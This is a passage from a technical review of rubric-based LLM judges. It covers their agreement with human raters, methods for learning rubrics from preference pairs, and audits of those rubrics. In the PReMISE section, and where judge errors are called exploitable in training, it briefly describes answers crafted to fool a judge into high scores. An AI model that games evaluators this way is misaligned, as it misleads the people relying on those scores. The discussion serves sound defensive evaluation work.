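Task quality is whether an answer meets requirements that a rater can verify. On this quality, judges' agreement with people was 88% as high as people's agreement with one another. On the other two qualities, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, it was 58% and 66% as high, although the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did. It's surprising that hallucinations count as subjective, since whether a claim is invented is a matter of fact, but people didn't agree on them much. Because the study had only one objective quality, it's hard to tell whether judges did better on it because it's verifiable or because it's easier to agree on.

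To find out whether averaging several judges helps, Mukherjee and colleagues treat each set of scores as a direction in space. The cosine of the angle between two sets is their correlation, so identical rankings can be at 0° and unrelated scores are at 90°. They hold out one person and measure how far that person and the judges are from the average of the other two people. The last column is a rough estimate from the agreement between people, assuming that their errors are independent:

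| Quality rated | One person | One judge | Five judges averaged | Unlimited judges | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 56.4° | 60.7° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 37° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 64.4° | 75.4° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 43° |
| Hallucinations | 63.8° | 73.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 43° |

On task quality, the average of two judges is already closer than one person is. On the subjective qualities, Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no panel of these judges would match one person, though for hallucinations that conclusion rests on an extrapolated gap of less than one degree. The comparison with a large panel of people is more informative. Adding people would keep improving the average long after adding judges stopped helping, because the judges' ratings differ from people's in similar ways. In a separate set of health answers, for example, the judges rewarded medical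 completeness, while people cared more about whether the advice was affordable and reassuring.

### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

Disagreement between judges might still show which criteria are ambiguous. Han and Kim tested whether rewriting those criteria helps, and they used no human labels to choose or edit them.

An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split the broader rubrics of three datasets into 75 smaller criteria. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then judged a fifth of the material. For each quality, the researchers selected the criteria on which pairs of judges disagreed most, up to half of the total, with a maximum of five. The editor rewrote each selected criterion after seeing the disputed answers and the judges' reasons. Where all the judges had passed some answers and failed others, the editor could also add those answers as examples.

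Adding examples to any criterion might raise agreement, so as a control the researchers had the editor treat an equal number of randomly chosen, unselected criteria in the same way, 23 in each version. They also preregistered their hypotheses and tests before seeing results, though in their own version-control system rather than an outside registry. They would count a rise in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

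The five judges then scored the remaining material with each version of the rubrics. SummEval has news summaries that experts rated, HealthBench has physicians' verdicts, and USR has ratings of chatbot conversation:

| Dataset | Alpha between judges, compared with original | Alpha between judges, compared with random edits | Agreement with people, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
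| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The last column uses a different measure for each dataset. For SummEval, it is Kendall's tau, which is the share of summary pairs that judges and experts rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders, adjusted for ties.

Only the two SummEval gains in alpha met the criteria. Clarifying the contested criteria raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while random edits left it at 0.572, so choosing the right criteria mattered. But agreement with the experts didn't detectably change, and the confidence interval of −0.037 to 0.021 is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

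HealthBench was a weaker test because the five edited criteria applied to only 15% of the cases and none of those criteria gained examples. On USR, agreement was already high for several qualities. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly less after edits to contested criteria than after random edits. The intervals for all three differences include zero, so this is at most weak evidence of a real effect.

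The editor and three of the judges are Claude models, so agreement may have risen because they read the new wording the same way. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement also rose among three small judges from different companies, from a kappa of 0.578 to 0.654 on SummEval.

The tram ride in Lisbon helps explain this result. Suppose judges disagree about whether it counts as a rest stop, and the editor adds "including time seated on public transport" to the criterion. Every judge may now pass the tour, but the parents may have wanted a bench and a coffee. The judges' disagreement shows that the criterion has two readings, but not which one the user meant. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide how to fix them.

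### Dropping the criteria that judges dispute

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, report what looks like the opposite result. They also use disagreement between judges to find unreliable criteria, but they discard them. Each criterion gets a score:

measurability = (1 + answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + answers judged)

If three judges all agree on 9 of 10 answers, the score is 10/12 = 0.83. If they agree on 7 of 10, it is 8/12 = 0.67. On a set of legal tasks, keeping only criteria that scored at least 0.80 raised the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743.

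Both findings can hold because the two studies measure agreement on different things. Suppose a judge gets 90% of 60 verdicts right on clear criteria and 60% of 40 verdicts right on disputed criteria, for 78 correct out of 100 (54 + 24). Dropping the disputed criteria raises its accuracy to 90% without changing any verdict. If an editor rewrites them instead, the judges may all agree, but accuracy stays at 78% unless the new wording matches what people meant more often than the old wording did.

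Dropping criteria is sensible if the rest still cover what the user wants, but on two sets of financial tasks, the 0.80 threshold removed more than half of the criteria. When judges disagree on an important criterion, having people give the verdicts is better than dropping it.

Filtering also does not remove bias that the judges share. On the legal tasks, judges marked between 55.6% and 62.9% of criteria as met, while people marked 47.1%. A criterion's measurability correlated only weakly (0.127) with how well the judges matched people on it. The correlation was above 0.55 on the financial tasks, but the reference labels there came from a model. Chen and colleagues say that consistent judging is necessary but not sufficient for experts to endorse a criterion.

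An even stricter filter would keep a criterion only if the judges agreed on every answer. This would often reject good criteria because judges make occasional mistakes. If each of three judges independently gets 4.5% of verdicts wrong, a sound criterion has only about a 25% chance of passing with ten answers, and less with more answers.

### Changes to a rubric that bring judges closer to people

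Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, took existing human scores and changed only the rubric that the judge saw. They used school essays, and answers to instructions that experts had broken down into yes-or-no questions. These are some of their results, as Kendall's tau between judge and human scores:

| Judge and task | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call each, plus examples and context |
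|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, word choice in essays | 0.439 | 0.452 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4o, content of essays | 0.696 | 0.673 | 0.698 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, word choice in essays | 0.527 | 0.547 | 0.507 |
| GPT-4o, following instructions | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, following instructions | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

Separate calls made by far the biggest difference on the instruction task. When the judges answered all the questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes". On essays, separate calls usually helped, but the effect was smaller and sometimes negative.

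Examples and context helped GPT-4o on nearly every essay criterion, but on one set of essays they made Llama worse on three of five criteria. On the instruction task, they helped neither judge much. The example essays answered the same assignment as the essay being scored, but each instruction has its own questions, so an example from another instruction illustrates different criteria. The same problem arises when a rubric is written for a single request and the examples come from other requests.

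Examples can also change how strict a judge is. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots respect human rights, a judge called Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every compliant answer it wrongly flagged. When Fanar was given examples, the ratio fell to about five to one. Across the judges, examples changed how readily they flagged violations but didn't always improve their agreement with people.

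The evidence on complexity is less direct. For the essay assignment with the most complicated overall rubric, splitting the rubric into separate qualities usually improved GPT-4o's agreement with people, from 0.437 to as much as 0.464, even in a single call. For two assignments with simpler rubrics, splitting usually reduced it. This suggests splitting criteria that require a judge to weigh several things and keeping simple ones whole. But the assignments also differed in other ways, and the separate qualities had their own human scores.

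These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may depend less on the format. Rao and Callison-Burch tested 2026 models with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric, and the judges made the same errors as one another in both formats.

### Validating a judge

A quick test with obviously good and bad answers is a useful start. Han and Kim wrote 30 such answers and found that two judges gave the wrong verdict on a HealthBench criterion that passes a reply only if it asks no follow-up questions. One judge correctly wrote that the reply asked questions and should fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Negative wording makes this mistake easy, so it's worth checking that the judge uses "met" as intended.

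The main test needs human verdicts on answers that nobody used to write the rubric or adjust the judge's instructions. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged answers to 159 questions, three for each of 53 conditions. None of the physicians had helped write the rubrics, and none saw the others' verdicts or the judge's. All the answers came from a single model, which is a weakness because the judge may make different errors on another model's answers.

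At least two people should judge each answer, so that the model judge's agreement with people can be compared with their agreement with each other. In Hisada and colleagues' sample, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51. A model judge that agreed with a physician 76% of the time would therefore be doing about as well as a second physician. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), the kappa between two people was only 0.395, while the kappa between judge and human was between 0.405 and 0.469 on the same items. There were only 30 items, too few to show that the judge was any better than a person.

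The clinical benchmark compares each physician with the verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician decides when those two disagree. Its main measure is macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even if one is much rarer:

F1 for "met" = 2 × correct "met" / (2 × correct "met" + wrong "met" + missed "met")

macro F1 = (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met") / 2

The judge is acceptable if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is too generous, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes the judge more likely to pass. A better condition would require the bottom of the interval to be above a minimum chosen in advance.

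Overall agreement can hide serious problems with particular criteria, so the results should be broken down by criterion. Where each criterion appears only once, as in a rubric for a single request, similar criteria can be grouped, such as all those about safety warnings. HealthBench's GPT-4.1 judge, for example, has a macro F1 of 0.709, near the top of the range between physicians, which runs from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme, but Borgohain and Mariathas point out that easy cases dominate such averages. They also suggest keeping every physician's verdict, to distinguish a judge that sides with a minority of physicians from one that is simply wrong.

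False positives, where the judge says "met" and people say "not met", need a separate count from false negatives. Suppose people judged 200 tours and found that 160 met the rest-stop criterion:

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement with people | 90% | 90% |
| False positives | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| False negatives | 0 of 160 | 20 of 160 |
| Share of tours marked "met" | 90% | 70% |

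Judge X misses half of the bad tours, while Judge Y catches them all but also marks some good ones as bad. Y is clearly better for a safety criterion, and X's errors are also the ones a model can learn to exploit in training.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026), models checked sentence pairs in a language test for faulty items. Their agreement with the majority of human judges was between 93.7% and 95.3%, higher than that of a panel of five people. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, and the models found 9% to 20% of those, compared with 47% for a single person.

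*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of truly "met" cases it marks as met, and its specificity, the share of truly "not met" cases it marks as not met. These also allow a correction to its overall results:

true share met = (judge's share met + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Judge X has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, so its 90% becomes (0.9 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.5 = 80%, the figure people gave. The correction fixes the average but not the individual verdicts, so it doesn't show which tours X wrongly passed.

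It can also fail badly when the denominator is small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a biology test where the judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones for one of the models. Several correction methods then confidently ranked the wrong model higher. The paper advises against assuming that error rates measured on one model's answers apply to another's, and recommends reporting confidence intervals and the number of human labels.

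To estimate a false-positive rate of about 20% to within five percentage points, a team needs roughly 250 cases that people marked "not met". If 77% of verdicts are "met", as in HealthBench, getting that many takes about 1,070 human verdicts, and more if many of them concern the same answers. With only 50 "not met" cases, the margin of error is about eleven points.

Finally, at least the quick test needs to be repeated after any change of model, prompt or software. Han and Kim found that one provider's service followed their required output format in all 20 ordinary requests, but in none when they sent the same 20 requests as a batch.

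## Learning criteria from preference pairs

Human labels can supply criteria as well as test a judge. Developers have collected millions of preference pairs, and the people who labeled them presumably had reasons for many of their choices, even if nobody wrote those reasons down. Several research groups try to recover the reasons by looking for written criteria that would lead a judge to make the same choices.

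Suppose the Lisbon user prefers Answer A, which has the hourly rest stops, to Answer B, which has the opening hours. "Includes a rest stop every hour" would explain the choice, but "Leaves out opening hours" would explain it equally well, as would "Is the longer answer" if Answer A is longer. More pairs can rule out some explanations. If the user also prefers a shorter answer with rest stops to a longer one without them, length can't explain both choices. But no number of pairs can rule out an explanation that always coincides with the real reason.

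*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2024) addresses an early form of this task. It reverses Constitutional AI by starting with the choices and compressing them into a short list of principles.

### Propose, test, revise, select

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* that the inverse method often doesn't verify its principles, which leaves a collection of fragmented rules. Their method, Auto-Rubric, searches for the rubric that helps a judge pick the preferred answer in as many pairs as possible. Training a reward model has much the same goal, but it works by adjusting millions of numbers in small steps. Auto-Rubric can't adjust English sentences that way, so it uses trial and error.

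For each preference pair, a language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the request, both answers and the label, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice. A judge then compares the two answers using those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, the model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the share of pairs the judge got right rose from 86.1% to 95.8% over these revisions.

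That second figure is less impressive than it looks, because each set of criteria has to work only on the pair it came from. The criterion "Stops at the Miradouro da Graça" would pass if only the preferred tour mentioned that viewpoint. Results on new pairs are better evidence. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the tested and revised criteria scored 88.1% on RM-Bench, a test that separates an answer's content from its style, compared with 86.1% for criteria from a single attempt and 85.8% for criteria that the model revised without testing them.

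The next stage removes repetition. A separate model turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions. Auto-Rubric then builds a set by repeatedly adding the criterion that most increases the coding rate:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here E is the matrix whose columns are the vectors, n is the number of criteria in the set, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant, det, grows with the volume that the vectors span. Vectors that point the same way span little volume, and vectors at right angles span a lot. If every vector has length 1, the formula gives these values:

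| Criteria in the set | Coding rate |
|---|---|
| Rest stops | 0.80 |
| Rest stops, and the same criterion again | 0.80 |
| Rest stops and opening hours (unrelated) | 1.10 |
| Rest stops, opening hours, and rest stops again | 1.07 |
| Rest stops, opening hours and steep climbs (all unrelated) | 1.27 |

Adding a duplicate therefore adds nothing to a set of one criterion and makes a set of two slightly worse, because n appears in the denominator. On RewardBench2, where the judge usually picks the best of four answers, choosing criteria this way gave an accuracy of 82.3%, compared with 79.1% for choosing them at random.

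But the formula doesn't use preference labels. It rewards variety, so a strange criterion that happened to fit one pair can score well because no other criterion resembles it. Only the earlier test on that one pair can filter it out.

Auto-Rubric processes the pairs in batches of ten and stops when new batches no longer raise the coding rate enough. It stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria, which a model then grouped under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage, and fidelity to context. Xie and colleagues take the early stop as a sign that a small set of principles governs human preferences. That may be partly true, but the stopping point also depends on ε, and the coding rate measures whether new criteria sound different, not whether existing ones explain the remaining choices.

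### How much the 70 pairs contribute

The main result is that Qwen3-8B, a small model, reached 80.91% on RewardBench2 with the learned rubric. A reward model built on the same Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs reached 78.20%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a reduction in data of about 370,000 times. The other results for Qwen3-8B make the comparison less dramatic:

| Method | RewardBench2 |
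|---|---|
| Judge with no rubric | 74.37 |
| Judge with a general hand-written prompt | 78.93 |
| Judge with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73 |
| Judge with the Auto-Rubric criteria | 80.91 |
| Trained reward model | 78.20 |

Most of the 80.91% came from Qwen3-8B's own training, which the count of 70 preference pairs leaves out. A hand-written prompt that used none of the pairs was enough to beat the reward model. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker judge of about the same size, improved only from 43.8% to 45.4% with criteria learned from the same dataset.

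The comparison also favored the judge, which used criteria written by a model four times its size and took a majority vote over ten rounds of reasoning per item. A reward model scores each answer in a single pass. The result also depends on which reward model the judge is compared with. Another from the same family, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 86.5%.

The comparison between prompts is fairer because every prompted judge got the same number of votes. In that comparison, Auto-Rubric scored 1.2 points higher than the inverse method with Qwen3-8B but 0.3 points lower with Qwen3-32B. Its advantage was clearer in the four-test average with Qwen3-32B, at 86.3% against 83.5%. The 70 pairs therefore seem to have improved the judge, but by far less than the headline comparison suggests.

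### Training a model to write the rubric

Auto-Rubric produces a single rubric for all requests, so it can't include a criterion specific to one request, such as whether a tour of Lisbon avoids the hills. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs to train a model that writes a new rubric for each request.

The researchers first show a language model a request with a better and a worse answer, and ask for criteria that separate the two. The model writes "hard rules", which come from explicit instructions, and "principles", which describe qualities not stated in the request. The same model then judges the pair with its rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the worse answer. Finally, they train one copy of Qwen3-8B to write such rubrics and another to judge with them.

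During training, the rubric writer sees only the request. It learns to reproduce criteria that another model could write only after seeing the answers, and so to anticipate how answers to this kind of request tend to go wrong. This addresses the weakness of rubrics written from the request alone. On tests of preference and instruction following, the trained pair of models averaged 70.1%, compared with 57.7% for an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics.

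One request in these tests asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges chose an answer that broke the limit, and one of them praised its detail. The trained writer made the limit a hard rule, and the trained judge applied it before considering the imagery.

Both models learn by imitation, without feedback on whether the writer's rubrics help the judge. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that feedback. Its system, Rubric-ARM, starts with the same kind of imitation and then trains both models by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

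The rubric writer receives a reward of 1 if the judge, using its rubric, picks the answer labelled as preferred, and 0 otherwise. The judge receives the same reward for a correct pick, and a further reward for following the required format, which is to explain its verdict on each criterion before choosing. Without the format reward, a judge could ignore the rubric and choose an answer without it.

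The researchers train the two models in turns because each one's reward depends on the other. If both changed at once, a good rubric could get no reward because the judge had just become worse at applying it. They freeze the writer and train the judge on a stored rubric for each pair, then freeze the judge and train the writer.

Training starts with the judge because a poor judge gives the writer a noisy reward. If the judge picks correctly with probability p, part of the noise in the writer's training is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Differences between the rubrics the writer tries add more noise, which is absent from the judge's training because its rubrics are fixed. Xu and colleagues prove that early in training the writer's updates are noisier overall than the judge's, assuming the writer's updates aren't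 much smaller.

Rubric-ARM, which trains the judge first, raised the average from 70.1% to 74.8%. Training the writer first gave 72.4%, but one test, on following precise instructions, accounts for about 70% of the gap between the two orders. Accuracy on that test was 41.9% with the judge trained first and 24.4% with the writer trained first. Across the other nine tests, the order made an average difference of less than one point. The proof gives a sensible reason to train the judge first, but the experiment gives only modest support for it.

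Training rewards neither model for finding the reason behind a choice. A vague criterion such as "Is thorough and detailed" gets the same reward as a precise one if it leads the judge to the same answer. Some of the labels also come from models rather than people. UltraFeedback, one of the main sources for *OpenRubrics*, uses scores from GPT-4, and for science and medicine, reward models picked the better answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may carry over biases from these models and datasets.

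### Teaching a judge to reject a rubric

A trained rubric writer will still produce some bad rubrics, and a judge that follows them can do worse than one with no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured this effect on 300 difficult pairs from RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style. For each pair, they had GPT-5 pick one good and one bad rubric from several that Qwen3-8B had written. A judge built on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with the good rubrics and 49.3% with the bad ones. GPT-5 had access to the correct answers when it graded the rubrics, so these figures show how much a rubric can change a judge's accuracy, but not how easily good rubrics can be identified in advance.

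C2 trains the judge to make that distinction. It needs examples of helpful and misleading rubrics, and gets them by measuring how each rubric changes the judge's confidence:

margin = log(probability of the preferred answer) − log(probability of the other answer)

A positive margin means that the judge favours the right answer. Suppose a judge without a rubric gives the preferred Lisbon tour a 40% chance of being better, for a margin of −0.41. These are the labels for three possible rubrics:

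| Chance given to the preferred tour | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | helpful |
| 45% | −0.20 | neither |
| 20% | −1.39 | misleading |

The rubric in the middle row improves the judge's estimate but still leads to the wrong choice, so C2 doesn't use it. A helpful rubric has to lead to the right choice and give a better estimate than using no rubric. C2 samples 16 rubrics for each pair and keeps the most helpful and the most misleading.

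The writer learns to prefer the helpful rubric. The judge learns by reinforcement, with rewards for the right format, the right answer and the right label for the rubric. After training, the judge reads a rubric and labels it helpful or unhelpful. If the label is "unhelpful", the system discards the rubric and runs the judge again without one.

Using 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, Qwen3-8B trained with C2 reached 87.8% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary judge trained on the same pairs without rubrics. Average accuracy over four tests rose from 74.7% to 78.5%, about what the ordinary judge achieved when given rubrics from a model four times as large. C2 uses about two and a half times as much computation as the ordinary judge, but it stayed roughly two points ahead on RewardBench when the ordinary judge used the same amount to vote over repeated judgments.

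Rejecting rubrics matters most when many are bad. When Kawabata and Sugawara changed the mix from 90% good rubrics to 90% bad ones, the ordinary judge's accuracy fell from 73% to 52%, while C2's fell only from 76% to 70%. Weaker models benefit less. With Tulu 3, an older 8B model, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when most rubrics were good, perhaps because it rejected some useful ones.

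In C2, a "misleading" rubric is any rubric that leads the judge away from the label. If a rater picked the longer tour out of habit, a rubric that correctly favoured the shorter one would count as misleading, and C2 would train the judge not to rely on it.

### Learning from close calls

Sun and colleagues set out to close the rubric gap between models and people. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, is named after the support vector machine, a classic way of separating two groups of data points with a boundary. The points near the boundary matter most for placing it, because almost any boundary would put the obvious cases on the correct side.

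The method applies this idea to preference pairs from HelpSteer3. A model reads the pairs and lists criteria that the preferred answer meets better than the other one does. These form a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria, and a small network learns to use the words in a request to predict which criteria suit it. The system then looks for pairs where the criteria favor the wrong answer or only narrowly favor the preferred one. For each, a model writes a plausible new answer that is worse than the preferred one in some important way, and the system derives more criteria from these harder pairs. The researchers run three rounds of this process.

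With the learned criteria, GPT-OSS-120B came within 0.3 points of its RubricBench score with human-written rubrics. With rubrics it wrote itself, it scored only 59.0%. Each part of the method contributed:

| Version | RubricBench |
|---|---|
| Full method | 82.8 |
| No specially written bad answers | 79.0 |
| No focus on close calls | 77.6 |
| Asks what makes a good answer, not what separates the two | 73.5 |
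| Gives the selected criteria equal weight | 64.3 |

The last row suggests that much of the gain depends on weights fitted to the preferences, not just on the wording of the criteria. The criteria also work with other judges. They raised the average accuracy of five judges from 57.4% to 80.6% without retraining.

The learned criteria and the human rubrics were right on almost the same number of pairs (950 and 953 out of 1,147), but they often differed on individual pairs. Both were right on 798 pairs, only the learned criteria on 152, only the human rubrics on 155, and neither on 42. They disagreed on 26.8% of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 33 pairs, which is close to the actual 42. When the two agreed, they were right 95% of the time, so a team that can use both could accept the verdicts they agree on and send the rest to a person.

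The disagreements also show what the bank is missing. When one user asked for a polished version of a self-introduction, the learned criteria favoured neat bullet points of advice over an actual rewrite, because the bank had no criterion for whether the answer had done the task. In another case, a user asked for a polite email, and the learned criteria correctly favoured a short reply over one that added unrequested topics, while the human rubric had rewarded the longer reply for being complete.

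The gains are much smaller on ordinary tests. Across RewardBench, RewardBench2 and RM-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 87.2% with the learned criteria. RubricBench contains many pairs where the worse answer is longer or tidier, so a criterion such as "avoids unrequested expansion" may be unusually useful there. The system scored 81.5% on RubricBench with just one criterion per request, which fits that explanation but could also mean that one decisive criterion is often enough. Comparing the system with a judge that always picks the shorter answer would help show which explanation is right.

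### Auditing learned rubrics

All these methods rely heavily on whether a judge with the rubric picks the preferred answer. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, test whether that is enough. They audit a rubric on four axes:

- Structure: whether each criterion tests one thing, doesn't contradict itself, has a clear scope, and is concrete enough to check from the answer.
- Reliability: whether different judges agree, and whether a judge gives the same verdict when it repeats the comparison or reads a reworded criterion.
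- Preference fit: whether the rubric applies to the requests and helps a judge predict people's choices.
- Robustness: how often an answer can get a high score on a criterion while violating its purpose.

For the last axis, one model writes answers designed to fool the judge. An answer succeeds if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and a second model that isn't shown the score confirms that the answer exploits the criterion.

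The audit covers rubrics from six methods on four preference datasets. Besides Auto-Rubric and Inverse Constitutional AI, they include AutoRule, which extracts rules from a model's written reasoning about preferences, and CritiQ, which its developers designed for judging the quality of training data. AgentEval works from a description of the task and sees no preferences at all. The sixth is Roy and colleagues' own method, which lists 5 to 15 differences for each of 1,000 pairs and merges them into 20 criteria. They also tested repaired versions of those criteria:

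| Rubric | Structure, out of 5 | Alpha between judges | Judge picks preferred answer | Judge fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 67.5% | 51.7% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 68.2% | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 68.1% | 43.9% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 4.21 | 0.531 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
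| PReMISE, reselected | 3.83 | 0.499 | 68.6% | 43.2% |
| PReMISE, rewritten | 4.39 | 0.519 | 64.9% | 36.0% |

No rubric is best in every column. Auto-Rubric is the most accurate and the most resistant to attacks, but judges agree least on its criteria. Judges agree fairly well on the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, but attacks on those principles succeed more than half the time.

The methods' scores in the accuracy column differ very little. AgentEval, which used no preference data, did as well as AutoRule and CritiQ, and better than Inverse Constitutional AI. On UltraFeedback, Roy and colleagues found that only 3% of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria applied to a typical request, an average of less than one criterion per request. (Xie and colleagues reported much wider coverage for their five broad headings.) Criteria that rarely apply probably can't explain most of the choices. More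 likely, the judge relies largely on its own standards of quality, whichever rubric it is given, and so can predict preferences well even with a rubric that explains few of them.

Roy and colleagues' first selection favoured criteria on which paired answers often differ. Two answers almost always differ in length, for example, but the longer one may be preferred only about half the time. The reselected version keeps only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher, which raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. But with Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges, the reselected rubric did worse than no rubric.

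A model rewrites the criterion using the successful attacks, which are the answers that fooled the judge. It might add a maximum score for answers with a certain fault, or a clause on what not to reward. Roy and colleagues accept an edit only if it lowers the rate of successful attacks without reducing agreement between judges on a separate set of examples. For the Lisbon tour, "Includes a rest stop every hour" might gain the clause "Do not give credit for a stop with nowhere to sit".

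Rewriting cut the share of attacks that fooled the judge from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha barely changed. The true rates may be lower, because a majority of three people agreed with only 72.7% of the exploits the checking model reported. If that agreement rate is the same for both versions, the confirmed rates would be about 34% and 26%, not counting exploits the checking model missed. Neither repair can replace the other, since the reselected criteria are still easy to fool and the rewritten ones predict preferences no better than before.

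### When a criterion encodes a bias

A criterion can predict people's choices because it captures either something they want or a bias in how they choose. For example, raters in a hurry may favour long answers because they look thorough. A method that learns from those choices could then produce the criterion "Describes each stop in detail". It sounds reasonable, and a judge that uses it would agree with the raters more often than chance.

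The label tests in Auto-Rubric, *OpenRubrics*, Rubric-ARM and C2 can't detect this problem, because a biased criterion passes them for the same reason a good one does. The reselection in PReMISE can't either. It removes length as a criterion if longer answers win half the time, but may keep it as a strong one if raters favour longer answers.

A team can check for a known bias by looking at whether the criterion still predicts choices once the bias is taken into account. Suppose exactly one tour in each of 1,000 pairs describes its stops in detail:

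| | Pairs | Detailed tour preferred | Longer tour preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detailed tour is longer | 700 | 455 (65%) | 455 (65%) |
| The detailed tour is shorter | 300 | 105 (35%) | 195 (65%) |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 560 (56%) | 650 (65%) |

Knowing which tour is more detailed doesn't help predict the winner once we know which is longer. The more detailed tour wins 56% of the time, but the longer tour wins 65% of the time whether or not it is also the more detailed one. If detail mattered in its own right, the longer tour would win more often when it was also more detailed.

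This check works only for biases that someone thought to measure. Reading the criteria can reveal others, which is an advantage over a reward model. In the bank that Sun and colleagues learned, 118 of the 159 criteria about code concern formatting, such as whether the code is in a properly marked block. They attribute this to the HelpSteer3 preferences, which often depend on how the code looks rather than whether it works. The human rubrics did better than the learned ones on code, where tidy but broken programs could score well. But reading the criteria won't reveal every bias, because a judge may apply a sensible criterion in a biased way. For example, Auto-Rubric's heading about coverage requires answers to be comprehensive and sufficiently detailed, and a judge could assess both by length.

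Tests that set style against substance are harder to pass by accident. On the hard chat questions in RM-Bench, Auto-Rubric's criteria raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37.0% to 50.9%, a large improvement, but only to about the level of guessing. Sun and colleagues ran Rubric-ARM on RubricBench, where it scored 48.6% overall and 28.8% on safety. The scores could be low because Rubric-ARM learned from ordinary pairs to prefer attractive answers, but its models are also much smaller than GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 55.2% with no rubric.

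Xie and colleagues also used their rubric to label preference pairs and trained a small chatbot on them. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, was 54.2%, and rose to 57.0% after an adjustment for length and formatting. The win rate of a chatbot trained with a standard reward model fell from 55.1% to 50.3% after the same adjustment. The written criteria therefore seem to have encouraged less padding than the reward model did, at least in this case.

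Editing an answer tests the judge more directly. A team can pad a tour with sentences that add nothing and see whether the verdict on "Describes each stop in detail" changes. If it does, the judge is partly measuring length. To find out whether people care about the criterion itself, the team can show them two tours of equal length that differ only in how well they describe the stops.

A criterion that passes these tests still reflects the preferences of the people who made the choices, and the current user may want something different. Raters in general may like detailed descriptions, while the Lisbon user wants a route that fits on one printed page. Since the criteria are in plain language, the user can read them and delete the ones that don't apply.

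## Combining verdicts, or comparing answers instead

A rubric with the right criteria can still rank answers wrongly if the verdicts are combined badly, as happened when Sun and colleagues gave their learned criteria equal weights. Most rubric systems add up weighted verdicts, as the Lisbon rubric does. Some researchers calculate the sum differently, while others skip it and ask which of two answers is better.

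### What adding up assumes

Anyone who adds up weighted verdicts assumes that each criterion is worth the same whatever else is true of the answer, and that doing well on one criterion makes up for failing another. Two more Lisbon tours show where this goes wrong:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids steep climbs | 1.0 | met | met |
| Includes a rest stop every hour | 0.7 | met | not met |
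| Gives opening hours | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Names no place that does not exist | 0.9 | not met | met |
| Score | | 0.69 | 0.66 |

Answer C sends the parents to a museum that doesn't exist and includes opening hours for it. Answer D is just a list of real places on a flat route. C scores higher, but most users would prefer D because they can add their own rest stops.

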